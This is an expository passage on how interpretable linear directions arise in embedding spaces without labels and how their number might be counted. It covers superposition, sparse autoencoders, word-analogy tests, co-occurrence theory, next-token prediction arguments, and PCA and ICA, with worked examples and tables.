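# Interpretable linear directions in embedding spaces: how they arise without labels, and how to count them

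## Embedding spaces, directions and the different things a count can mean

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to an input such as a word, a text or an image. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space, and inputs with similar meanings tend to land near one another. The number of coordinates, d, is the dimension of the space. For text embeddings, d typically runs into the thousands, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). Some directions in these spaces match properties that people can name. For example, texts further along one direction have more to do with tennis, and texts further along another are more hostile. Such directions arise even though nobody gave the model labels for tennis or hostility. It is harder to say how many there are, partly because "how many" has at least six meanings, and the answers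 can differ by orders of magnitude.

A label is an answer that a person has attached to a training example, such as the word "dog" on a photograph. Training without labels takes its answers from the data itself. Early word-embedding models learned by predicting a word's neighbours in text. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Many models for search and image matching learn from pairs that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption, and training moves the vectors of matching items closer together and those of mismatched items further apart. In all these cases the vectors are a by-product of training, which keeps whatever numbers help with the task. A language model also computes new vectors at each layer, called its internal activations, and the same geometry applies to them.

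The standard example comes from word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if the space had a direction for gender and another for royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) list this result among the observations that led them to think of properties as directions.

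### A worked example

A made-up example has a space with d = 3 and four headlines, about tennis, cooking, banking and what tennis champions eat. Three unit vectors (vectors of length one) represent the topics. Tennis points along (1, 0, 0), cooking along (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and banking along (−0.5, −0.87, 0). A headline's value on a direction is its projection, calculated by multiplying the headline's vector and the direction's unit vector coordinate by coordinate and adding the products.

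| Headline | Vector | Value on tennis | Value on cooking | Value on banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooking | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Banking | (−0.5, −0.87, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Champions' diet | (0.5, 0.87, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The two headlines that involve tennis score 1 and 0.5 on the tennis direction, and the other two score −0.5. The weakest form of the claim that a property corresponds to a direction is that the direction sorts examples in this way. A stronger form adds that moving a vector along the direction changes the model's output. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates both with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". A probe for grammatical number projects the model's vector at the last word to predict that the subject is plural. A steering vector, when added to the same vector, makes "are"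 more likely than "is" as the next word. The probe and the steering vector can point in different directions.

The tennis headline in the table scores −0.5 on cooking rather than 0, even though it has nothing to do with cooking, and the diet headline scores only 0.5 on each of its two topics. This happens because the three topic directions lie in one plane, at 120 degrees to each other. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so each topic affects the scores on the others. This effect is usually called interference.

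Only the tennis direction runs along a coordinate axis, and that is an accident of the example. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply any invertible linear transformation to a word embedding, undo it in the weights that follow, and have a model with identical outputs and entirely different coordinates. The 212th number in an embedding therefore has no particular reason to mean anything, and researchers have to search for the directions that do. (Layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately are different: there the axes are special, and properties sometimes line up with them.)

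### The linear representation hypothesis

The general claim behind the example is the linear representation hypothesis. In the notation of Peng and colleagues it is the equation

f(x) = z1(x)a1 + z2(x)a2 + ... + zM(x)aM

where x is an input and f(x) is its vector of d numbers. The vectors a1 to aM are directions, the same for every input. The number z1(x) is the activation of feature 1 on x, meaning how strongly x has the first property, and it is zero when x lacks the property; z2(x) to zM(x) do the same for the other features. M is the number of features. For the diet headline the activations are 1 for tennis, 1 for cooking and 0 for banking, and adding the tennis and cooking vectors does give (0.5, 0.87, 0). With real models the equation holds only approximately, and something is always left over.

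The hypothesis is only that features add together once they have been computed. They can still be complicated functions of the input, as whether a text is sarcastic is of its words, and Elhage and colleagues expect nearly all features to be nonlinear functions of the input.

The equation does not define what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without firmly committing to any. If any function of the input is a feature, there are infinitely many, and "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat". If a feature must be a property that people understand, the definition excludes anything a model has learned that people have no concept for, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. They lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is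 slightly circular. Anyone who reports a value of M has chosen among such definitions, even if unknowingly.

Sparsity is the idea that only a few features are active on any one input, and k is the number of active features. Peng and colleagues give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". It involves tennis, two named players, a championship match, England and a decisive victory, while nearly every other conceivable property is zero.

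Superposition means storing more features than the space has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced it deliberately by training tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because these directions overlap, the features interfere with each other. Levine calculates that when two features at neighbouring corners of the pentagon are both active at strength 1, projecting onto the first feature's direction gives 1.31 rather than 1.

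A dictionary is a learned set of m directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild each vector. Researchers need one because a trained model does not come with a list of a1 to aM. They see only the vectors f(x) and have to infer both the directions and the activations. The common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary by rebuilding vectors from a few active entries. These entries are called latents, and they may or may not match features of the model.

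Notation varies between papers. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses d for the number of features and m for the dimension, almost the reverse of the usage above. Formulas from different papers therefore need to be put in the same notation before they are compared.

### Six questions in one phrase

The headline example is small enough to answer every version of "how many directions?" outright.

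| Question | Answer for the headlines | The answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| How many dimensions do the data span? | 2 | the inputs |
| How many directions could fit? | 3 at right angles, at least 6 with overlaps up to 0.5 | the overlap one tolerates |
| How many features can a readout recover? | 0 or 3 | the readout and the accuracy required |
| How many features does the model represent (M)? | 3, by stipulation | the definition of a feature |
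| How many latents does a dictionary hold (m)? | 5, say | the experimenter |
| How many latents pass a test of meaning? | 4, or 3 if the test is stricter | the test |

The data span two dimensions because every headline's third coordinate is zero. The dimension of the span can never exceed d, and it is a poor guide to M, since three features share this plane.

The number of directions that can fit in a space doesn't depend on the model that uses it. Three perpendicular directions fit in three dimensions. If we allow overlaps as large as those in the example, at least six fit, since the six lines through opposite corners of a regular icosahedron overlap pairwise by only 0.45. The number that can fit grows very fast with the dimension d, but it is only an upper limit, and a model may leave most of that capacity unused.

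A readout that projects onto a single vector cannot recover any of the three topic features exactly. The three topic directions add up to zero, so the readout's responses to the pure tennis, cooking and banking headlines also add up to zero, whereas a correct tennis readout would return 1, 0 and 0. The best such projection is off by a third. A nonlinear readout that can assume at most two topics are active recovers all three features exactly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement with red, green and blue in place of the topics. It also shows that recovery fails when all three colours are present, because a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same vector and no readout can separate them. If a yes or no is enough, a threshold at zero gets every cell of the headline table right, though it would miss a trace of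 cooking in a tennis story.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) turns this difference into two definitions. Linear representation is the equation above, which describes how features combine into a vector. Linear accessibility also requires a probe vector for each feature, such that projecting onto it recovers the feature's activation to within a stated error. Features can meet this requirement even if their directions overlap. In the paper's example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, yet both probes work perfectly because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Such probes exist for two features in a plane, but not for the three topics.

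M is 3 in the example only because the example was set up that way. An analyst who saw only the four vectors could reconstruct them just as exactly with four features, one for each headline, with one active at a time. A fifth headline, mostly about tennis with a little cooking, would be evidence against those four features, because its vector points along none of their directions. So the evidence for a value of M depends on how varied the inputs are and how many features the analyst allows to be active at once. Peng and colleagues say only that M is unknown and probably very large for real models.

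The experimenter picks the size of a dictionary, m, before training. With m = 5, training on the headlines might produce one latent for each of the three topics, one for tennis and cooking together, and one that never fires. Four of these latents respond to something a person can describe, but only three would pass a test that rejects combinations of other latents.

Real dictionaries show the same spread on a larger scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents. Roughly 65% of these never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token. The total, live and active counts all describe the same dictionary, and none of them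 is an estimate of M.

The number of feature combinations is also easy to mistake for the number of features. With three topics and at most two active, there are seven possible patterns, including the one with no active topics. Ivanitskiy and colleagues say that a model in superposition has far fewer active features than dimensions, far fewer dimensions than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. A model can therefore distinguish many more inputs than it has feature directions.

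### What the number would be good for

The main reason to want M is to know when a list of features is complete. Templeton and colleagues checked that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but found matching latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They concluded that the model contains many more features than they had extracted, probably orders of magnitude more. They had no estimate of the total and no way to tell when they would have reached it, and they wondered whether "all the features" was the right way to frame the question. An auditor who searches such a list for signs of deception and finds none has therefore learned little. The dictionary may still represent the missing information through combinations of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together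 identify New York City, even if it had no latent of its own.

The other reason is to compare models. Dictionary size is unsuitable for this because it depends on the experimenter's budget as much as on the model. Shi and colleagues propose a ratio called the packing degree, which is the number of features in superposition that a readout recovers, divided by the dimension of the space. The type of readout, the error allowed and the distribution of inputs are all held fixed. Their smallest case stores two features at opposite ends of a single line. If both are rarely active, the packing degree is 2 for a nonlinear readout and 0 for a linear readout with any error tolerance below one half. Two models can therefore be compared only under the same readout and tolerance. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing the feature directions, which researchers can inspect in toy models but don't know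 for trained language models.

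## Why training without labels produces linear directions

The arithmetic with "king" and "queen" dates from 2013, when Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported that many other relations between words behave similarly. They tested this with questions that each contain one complete pair of words and the first word of another pair. Given "debug", "debugging" and "scream", the solver subtracts the vector for "debug" from the vector for "debugging", adds the difference (the offset) to the vector for "scream", and answers with the word whose vector is closest to the sum. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

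If the same offset works for every pair of words in a relation, the relation has its own direction. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports that word embeddings scored between 40% and 75% on the most popular set of analogy questions, which has 19,544 items. A random guess from a vocabulary of many thousands of words would almost never be right.

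### What the analogy test measures

These scores make the offsets look more regular than they are, largely because the test excludes the three words in the question as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this rule for vectors from word2vec, a widely used embedding model. When the offset was added to the third word of the question, such as "scream", the closest word to the result was that same third word in 93% of cases and the second word in another 5%.

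With the rule back in place, an answer may be right only because the correct word is the nearest neighbour of the third one. "Bananas" lies close to "banana", so a solver could ignore the first pair and still get many plurals right. Linzen tried this shortcut and got 70% of the plural questions right. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45% right. Over all 14 relations, the proper method scored 60% and the shortcut about 24%, so the offset contributes something, but the results for single relations ranged from 13% to 90%.

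Another check is to reverse the questions, since an offset that leads from cities to states should also lead back. Reversing them cut accuracy on American cities and their states from 69% to 17%, partly because many cities share a state, so their offsets can't all be the same. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, even though capitals and countries match one to one.

Rogers and colleagues used a harder set of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations, on which the best model had scored under 30%. They found that accuracy falls as the word vectors in a question get further apart. They also cite earlier work in which a method trained on examples recovered relations that vector arithmetic had missed. So when an analogy fails, the vectors may still contain the information in some form other than a shared offset.

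Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the faults of the test from the question of whether the directions exist. Write b for the third word's vector, b\* for the right answer's, and o for the offset of the first pair. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of the right answer is

b·b\* + o·(b\* − b) + o·b

The first term measures how similar "scream" and "screaming" already are. Only the middle term compares the two offsets, and in practice it is almost always smaller than the first. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared offsets directly. For each relation, they took the true pairs and a set of shuffled pairs, such as France with Beijing. They then calculated how often two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, with 0.5 expected by chance.

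| Type of relation | Analogy test, input words excluded | Average cosine between offsets | The same for unrelated categories | True against shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 0.686 | 0.295 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (bake, baker) | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (Athens, Greece) | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.260 | 0.559 |
| Lexical (sofa, couch) | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.539 |

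The "unrelated categories" column is for random pairs whose first words come from one category and whose second words come from another. These pairs share no relation, yet for encyclopedic words their offsets are more parallel than those of pairs that do share one. This is because countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. A direction from countries to capitals can therefore exist even if following it from France is no more likely to lead to Paris than to Beijing.

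The last column is the best evidence that some of the directions are real. Grammatical inflections clearly have linear directions, while synonyms and similar relations score barely above chance. Even for inflections, the average cosine between offsets is only about 0.3, whereas it would be 1 if all the offsets pointed the same way. An explanation of linear directions therefore has to account for regularities that are approximate and much stronger for some properties than for others.

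### From co-occurrence counts to directions

Word2vec learns by predicting which words occur near which, so whatever it knows about gender or tense must be in those statistics. The usual way to express them is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For words i and j it is

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding both words in the same short window of text and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. It is zero if the words appear together exactly as often as chance would have it, and positive if they appear together more often. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the common version of word2vec implicitly factorises the table of all these values, shifted by a constant, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. To factorise the table means to find a short vector for each word such that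 multiplying the vectors of two words gives approximately their entry in the table.

This explains analogies if the word pairs also have matching co-occurrence ratios. "Dress" appears near "queen" more often than near "king", and the ratio must be the same for "woman" and "man". The ratios must also match for every other word, including neutral words like "kitchen" or "Tuesday". The logarithm turns equal ratios into equal differences, so the row for "queen" minus the row for "king" then equals the row for "woman" minus the row for "man". The four rows form a parallelogram, and vectors that reproduce the table exactly must form one too.

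Real ratios match only roughly, and real embeddings have far too few dimensions to reproduce the table exactly. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, built a model in which they could work out how much this matters. Each word is a list of M yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or not and royal or not. Every combination of attributes exists as a word. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others, so the ratio P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) is a product with one factor for each attribute. (The paper writes d for the number of attributes and K for the dimension of the embedding, which are M and d here.)

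Take the smallest interesting case, with M = 2. Sharing a gender adds 0.5 to the PMI of two words and differing in it subtracts 0.5. Royalty works the same way with a strength of 1. Leaving out a constant that is the same for all pairs, the table is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| woman | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| king | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
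| queen | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Subtracting the row for "man" from the row for "king" and adding the row for "woman" gives (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5), which is the row for "queen". Two numbers per word are enough to rebuild all sixteen entries. One is ±0.71 (±√0.5) for gender, and the other is ±1 for royalty. The factorisation finds one direction for each attribute, although the table records only how often words appear together.

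The same holds for any number of attributes M. The logarithm turns the product over attributes into a sum, and each attribute adds at most one to the rank of the table, meaning the number of dimensions needed to rebuild it exactly. The constant adds at most one more, so the rank is at most M + 1, however many words there are. Analogies hold exactly in this model, whatever the strengths of the attributes.

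If the embedding approximates the raw ratios instead of their logarithms, the attributes multiply and the table has extra layers for combinations of them. In the four-word example, one such layer gives 1 to "man" and "queen" and −1 to "woman" and "king". On that coordinate, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is −3, whereas "queen" is 1. When the attributes are weak, the combination layers are smaller than the attribute layers, so a small embedding omits them and the analogies still hold, but a larger embedding includes them. Korchinski and colleagues found that embeddings made from Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts with a vocabulary of 10,000 words also solved more analogies with the logarithm than without, and that their accuracy levelled off as the dimension increased.

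Their model also explains why labels, or even examples of a relation, are unnecessary. They zeroed the co-occurrences of all word pairs that illustrate a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", and the embedding still solved analogies of that kind nearly as well. Each word loses only one of the thousands of entries in its row of the co-occurrence matrix. A gender direction therefore comes mainly from how masculine and feminine words co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary. In simulations, the direction also persisted when they both added random noise to the counts and deleted 85% of the words.

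The assumptions are clearly false for English. "Bank" has several meanings, and some attributes depend on others, since only animals can be mammals. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Still, the model explains more than the earlier ratio argument, including the order in which structure appears as dimensions are added. Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese, who solved the training of a word2vec-like model in closed form in 2025, observed that order. As Korchinski and colleagues describe the observation, the strongest components of the co-occurrence table already separate aspects of meaning, and analogies become more accurate as the embedding keeps more components.

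Similar mathematics applies to predicting the next token. The training of a two-layer linear network has an exact solution if the loss is squared error, the inputs are suitable and the starting weights are very small. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses this solution to trace how concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics, the directions that account for most of the variation in them. Language models normally train with cross-entropy loss instead, so the solution is only a guide to what they do.

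### One vector for several meanings

Analogies concern differences between word vectors, but linear structure may also involve sums. The word "tie" can mean a garment or a drawn match, yet it gets only one vector, which may be a sum of vectors for its separate meanings. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li et al., 2016) derives what that vector should be from a model of how text is generated.

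In their model, every stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector c drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The words in the stretch are drawn independently, and word w has a probability proportional to exp(c·v), where v is its vector. Words whose vectors point along c are therefore likely to appear, so one can estimate c from the words that appear. As a result, a word's vector equals the average vector of the words around it, after a linear transformation that is the same for every word.

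The claim about meanings follows almost at once. Suppose 70% of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothes and 30% about sport. The average over all its contexts is then 0.7 times the average over the clothing contexts plus 0.3 times the average over the sporting ones. A linear transformation preserves such sums, so

v(tie) ≈ 0.7 v(tie, garment) + 0.3 v(tie, match)

In general, each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. The proof requires a very large corpus and a normalising factor in the probabilities that depends on the length of c but hardly on its direction. The second condition is plausible if word vectors spread fairly evenly through the space.

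Arora and colleagues tested the prediction with artificial ambiguity. They picked random pairs of unrelated words and replaced every occurrence of either word with one invented pseudoword. They then trained a vector for each pseudoword and compared it with the predicted weighted sum of the two original words' vectors. With GloVe, another common embedding method, the average cosine between the two was 0.91 for both 10 pairs and 1,000 pairs. It fell to 0.77 for 30,000 pairs, but by then pseudowords had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, so the original vectors were a poor reference for the senses. Their own embedding method scored lower, at 0.90, 0.72 and 0.75 for the same numbers of pairs. All these cosines are very high, since two random vectors in 300 dimensions have a cosine close to zero. The match is still far from exact. For GloVe, the squared error was 29% of the squared length of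 the predicted vector at 10 pairs and 51% at 30,000.

Naturally ambiguous words don't have a separate vector for each sense, so Arora and colleagues made sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. A word's vector should lie near the subspace that its sense vectors span. The average cosine between the two was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the span of three others.

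This is a small-scale example of the linear representation hypothesis, with senses as features and frequencies as activations. The theorem takes the senses as given. Without them, counting directions is difficult because, as Arora and colleagues note, there are infinitely many ways to write the vector for "tie" as a weighted sum. They therefore learned one dictionary for the whole vocabulary and settled on about 2,000 directions.

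### The argument from next-token prediction

A language model gives each context x a vector f(x) and each possible next token y a vector g(y), and it assigns y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, study how such a model represents concepts. They assume that M yes-or-no concepts underlie the text and that each token corresponds to a unique combination of them. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen".

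Their first argument concerns contexts that leave a concept open. When one divides the model's probability for "king" by its probability for "queen", the normalising factor cancels, and

log [ p(king | x) / p(queen | x) ] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

If the model has learned that male and female tokens have the same odds in every context that leaves gender open, then the left side is the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman" in each of these contexts. So g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same projection on every such context vector, and they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all these vectors. This is the same argument as the ratio argument for word embeddings.

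The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent. It fails if a context merely hints at gender, as a mention of coal mining might. Jiang and colleagues call the condition stringent, and in their simulations linear directions appeared even without it. Their second argument therefore relies on how training works.

Some contexts do settle gender. After a context that requires a male token, the probability of "queen" relative to "king" should be zero. This ratio is an exponential, which never reaches zero, so training keeps making the difference g(king) − g(queen) longer indefinitely. Each step of gradient descent (the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in whatever direction reduces the error) adds to this difference some multiple of each of the two context vectors, one for "male" and one for "female". As these additions accumulate, the starting value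 of the difference matters less. A known result about this kind of loss shows that the difference ends up pointing in the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the two contexts. The same contexts drive the growth of the difference between "man" and "woman", so it ends up pointing the same way, and the cosine between the two differences approaches 1.

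The theorem behind this argument covers a simplified case. It includes one concept at a time and only two contexts, one that settles the concept as true and one that settles it as false, both leaving everything else open. The context vectors stay fixed while the token vectors train. The loss includes only the part of next-token prediction that concerns the impossible tokens, on the grounds that this part dominates the direction in the long run. In a companion theorem, the context vectors also train and come to line up with the token differences, but all the vectors must start out perpendicular and equally long. Neither theorem covers the training of a complete language model, where thousands of concepts affect the same vectors at once.

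The simulations fill part of this gap. With three to seven concepts, random dependencies between them and as many dimensions as concepts, the token differences for a given concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. Jiang and colleagues report that the directions remained reasonably linear when they reduced the dimension below the number of concepts. They also found that in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, token differences for the same concept were noticeably aligned and those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. The difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was more aligned with the token difference for that concept than with those for unrelated concepts. These alignments were much weaker than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues mention that this may be because natural language is messier than seven binary concepts, or because some concepts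 take up more than one dimension.

### When features occur together

The accounts so far explain why a property has a direction, but they explain little about where the directions lie relative to one another. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that rarely occur together have directions that are spread apart, because any overlap causes interference. Prieto and colleagues show that this arrangement changes when features are correlated, as they are in real text.

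They took the 10,000 most frequent content words of a large Wikipedia corpus and recorded which of them appear in each passage. A small network then had to compress this list of ones and zeros into d numbers and reconstruct it. The features are the words themselves, so M is 10,000 by construction and nobody has to guess it. The reconstruction of word i is

ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i·w_j) f_j + b_i )

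where f_i is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, w_i is its direction (not necessarily of length one here), b_i is a constant and the sum runs over all other words. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference. If the words were unrelated, it would be noise, and the network would need the ReLU and a negative constant to remove it. But "Christmas" tends to appear in the same passages as "December". If their directions overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reconstructed value of "Christmas", usually correctly.

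The word "Beatles" is a strong example of this. If a passage contained only that word, the reconstruction would retain almost no trace of it. Real passages tend to include the band members' surnames too, which supply the missing evidence. In 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles", the word was reconstructed better in context than in isolation.

Whether a network uses correlations in this way depends on how much it has to compress and how it is trained. Prieto and colleagues made artificial data with twelve features whose correlations ran in a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the directions according to the correlations. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions and relied on the ReLU to filter out interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours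 the first arrangement because the total squared length of the directions is only about d, compared with about M when the network filters out interference. On the Wikipedia data, related words formed clusters with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

Correlations also change what a linear readout can recover. In the headline example, three topics in a plane had no exact linear readout because each topic could appear alone. If the amount of banking in a headline always followed from the amounts of tennis and cooking, two dimensions could carry all three topics and a linear readout could recover them exactly. In the 800-dimensional network, Prieto and colleagues found that the most frequent words, 522 in total, were in what they call linear superposition, meaning that their directions overlap with others but a linear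 readout still recovers them to a stated accuracy. Another 4,073 words reached that accuracy only with a nonlinear readout.

### What this implies for a count

Korchinski and colleagues come closest to offering a way to calculate M. If their model were exactly right, the rank of the PMI table would be at most M + 1, so measuring the rank would give a lower limit on M. In practice, noise in the counts gives the table full rank. But the components produced by attributes grow in proportion to the number of words in the vocabulary, while those due to noise grow only with its square root. With a large vocabulary, one could therefore count the components that stand out from the noise, though this would miss the weakest attributes. On Wikipedia the strengths of the components are broadly distributed, so it isn't obvious where to stop counting.

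This calculation also does not allow for superposition. Every word in the model has a value on every attribute, and analogies are perfect for all attributes only if the embedding has at least about M dimensions. A smaller embedding drops the weakest attributes, much as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did when their features were active most of the time. Representing more than d attributes in d dimensions requires sparsity, which the model does not assume. The model also needs many more words than attributes. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, M would have to be well below 10,000, although 14 attributes would be enough to give each word its own combination.

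The theory of Jiang and colleagues puts no such limit on M. The concept directions in LLaMA-2 are only nearly perpendicular, so M can be larger than d. But we can't use the theory to determine M either, because it starts from a list of M concepts and shows that training gives each one a direction under the stated conditions.

Both theories also need the right list of concepts, and they rely on the assumption of independence to identify it. Gender and royalty distinguish the words "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", but royalty and a strange attribute that is true of "man" and "queen" and false of "woman" and "king" distinguish them just as well. Gender is the better choice because its effect on co-occurrence, unlike the strange attribute's, is independent of royalty. But real features often violate independence, as Prieto and colleagues' data show. If "December" and "Christmas" always appeared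 together, we could not tell from any statistic of the text whether they were one feature or two.

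## Finding axes by rotation: principal and independent components

The theories of Korchinski, Jiang and their colleagues start from a list of features, but a researcher studying a trained model has only the vectors. In most embedding spaces the coordinate axes are arbitrary, so they don't help the researcher find the features.

### The rotation problem

Word2vec's training loss depends on its vectors only through inner products, the same calculation that gives a projection. The same is true of models that match photographs to captions by cosine similarity. Now rotate every vector in the same way, by multiplying it by a matrix R whose transpose undoes the rotation (RRᵀ = I). For any two vectors f and g,

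(fR)·(gR) = fRRᵀgᵀ = f·g

The loss is therefore unchanged, and it gives no reason to prefer one orientation of the space to another.

Suppose that tennis points along (1, 0) in a plane and cooking along (0, 1), so a headline about both is at (1, 1). Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves tennis to (0.71, 0.71), cooking to (−0.71, 0.71), and the headline to (0, 1.41). All lengths and angles stay the same, and projecting the headline onto the two rotated directions still gives 1 for each topic. But the first coordinate now measures tennis minus cooking, and the second measures their sum, so nobody could find the two feature directions by reading the coordinates one at a time.

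Inner products cannot determine the orientation of the axes, so any method for finding it needs other information. The two classical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis, use the shape of the point cloud.

### Choosing by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average vector, so that the cloud is centred on zero. It then takes the direction along which the projections vary most, then the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. If X is a matrix with one row for each of n inputs, all the directions come from a single decomposition,

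XᵀX / n = UD²Uᵀ

where the columns of U are the principal directions and the diagonal entries of D² are the variances along them.

PCA recovers the tennis and cooking directions if they are perpendicular and the two topics are uncorrelated and differ in variance. If each topic appears independently in 10% of headlines, always with strength 1, the variance is 0.09 in every direction of the plane, and the components PCA finds depend on random variation in the sample. Likewise, the principal components of the table of "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" separate gender from royalty only because the two attributes have different strengths, 0.5 and 1.

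PCA also fails when feature directions are not perpendicular, because it returns only perpendicular directions. If tennis and cooking were equally common and their directions were 60 degrees apart, the direction of greatest variance would lie halfway between them, so PCA would return their sum and their difference.

### Choosing by distance from the bell curve

Independent component analysis (ICA) was developed for problems such as separating two voices that two microphones have recorded together. Its model of the data is the equation of the linear representation hypothesis with M equal to d:

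x = s1a1 + s2a2 + ... + sdad

*Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) gives three conditions under which the data determine the directions a1 to ad, up to order, sign and scale. The activations s1 to sd must be statistically independent and non-Gaussian, and the matrix of directions must be square and invertible.

The calculation first whitens the data, using a linear transformation that makes all coordinates uncorrelated with a variance of 1. PCA provides one way to do this, Z = XUD⁻¹. Whitening stretches the space so that the directions of independent features become perpendicular, even if they started out 60 degrees apart. The second step therefore only has to find a rotation. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) note in *Independent Component Analysis* that this reduces the number of unknowns from d² to d(d − 1)/2. That leaves a single angle in a plane, and 44,850 numbers instead of 90,000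 in 300 dimensions.

The second step chooses the rotation R in S = ZR. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves. A projection that mixes two features therefore looks more Gaussian than a projection onto either one, and ICA searches for the least Gaussian projections. A simple measure is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is

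kurt(y) = E(y⁴) − 3

where E stands for the average. It is zero for a bell curve and positive for a variable that is usually near its average and occasionally far from it, as the activation of a sparse feature is. For two independent features and a direction at angle θ from the first,

kurt(s1 cos θ + s2 sin θ) = cos⁴θ kurt(s1) + sin⁴θ kurt(s2)

For the two topics that each appear in 10% of headlines, this gives:

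| Angle from the tennis direction | Variance before whitening | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.09 | 5.1 |
| 15° | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| 30° | 0.09 | 3.2 |
| 45° | 0.09 | 2.6 |

Kurtosis rises again beyond 45 degrees and returns to 5.1 at the cooking direction. PCA cannot identify the topic directions because the variance in the middle column is the same at every angle, but ICA can find both from the kurtosis in the last column. A few outliers can distort kurtosis, so the widely used FastICA algorithm replaces the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, such as log cosh y.

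Gaussian features defeat the method because their kurtosis is zero, and so it is zero at every angle. Choosing another measure doesn't help. The joint density of two independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 is

p(s1, s2) = (1/2π) exp(−(s1² + s2²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud is perfectly round, and a rotated copy is indistinguishable from the original. A single Gaussian feature does no harm, since its direction follows once all the others are known.

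### Why the mixture has to be linear

ICA also assumes that the data is a weighted sum of the features. Research on images has pursued disentanglement, in which a network gives each factor behind an image, such as the object's size or position, its own coordinate. This is more ambitious because the image can be any function of these factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee disentanglement (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2018).

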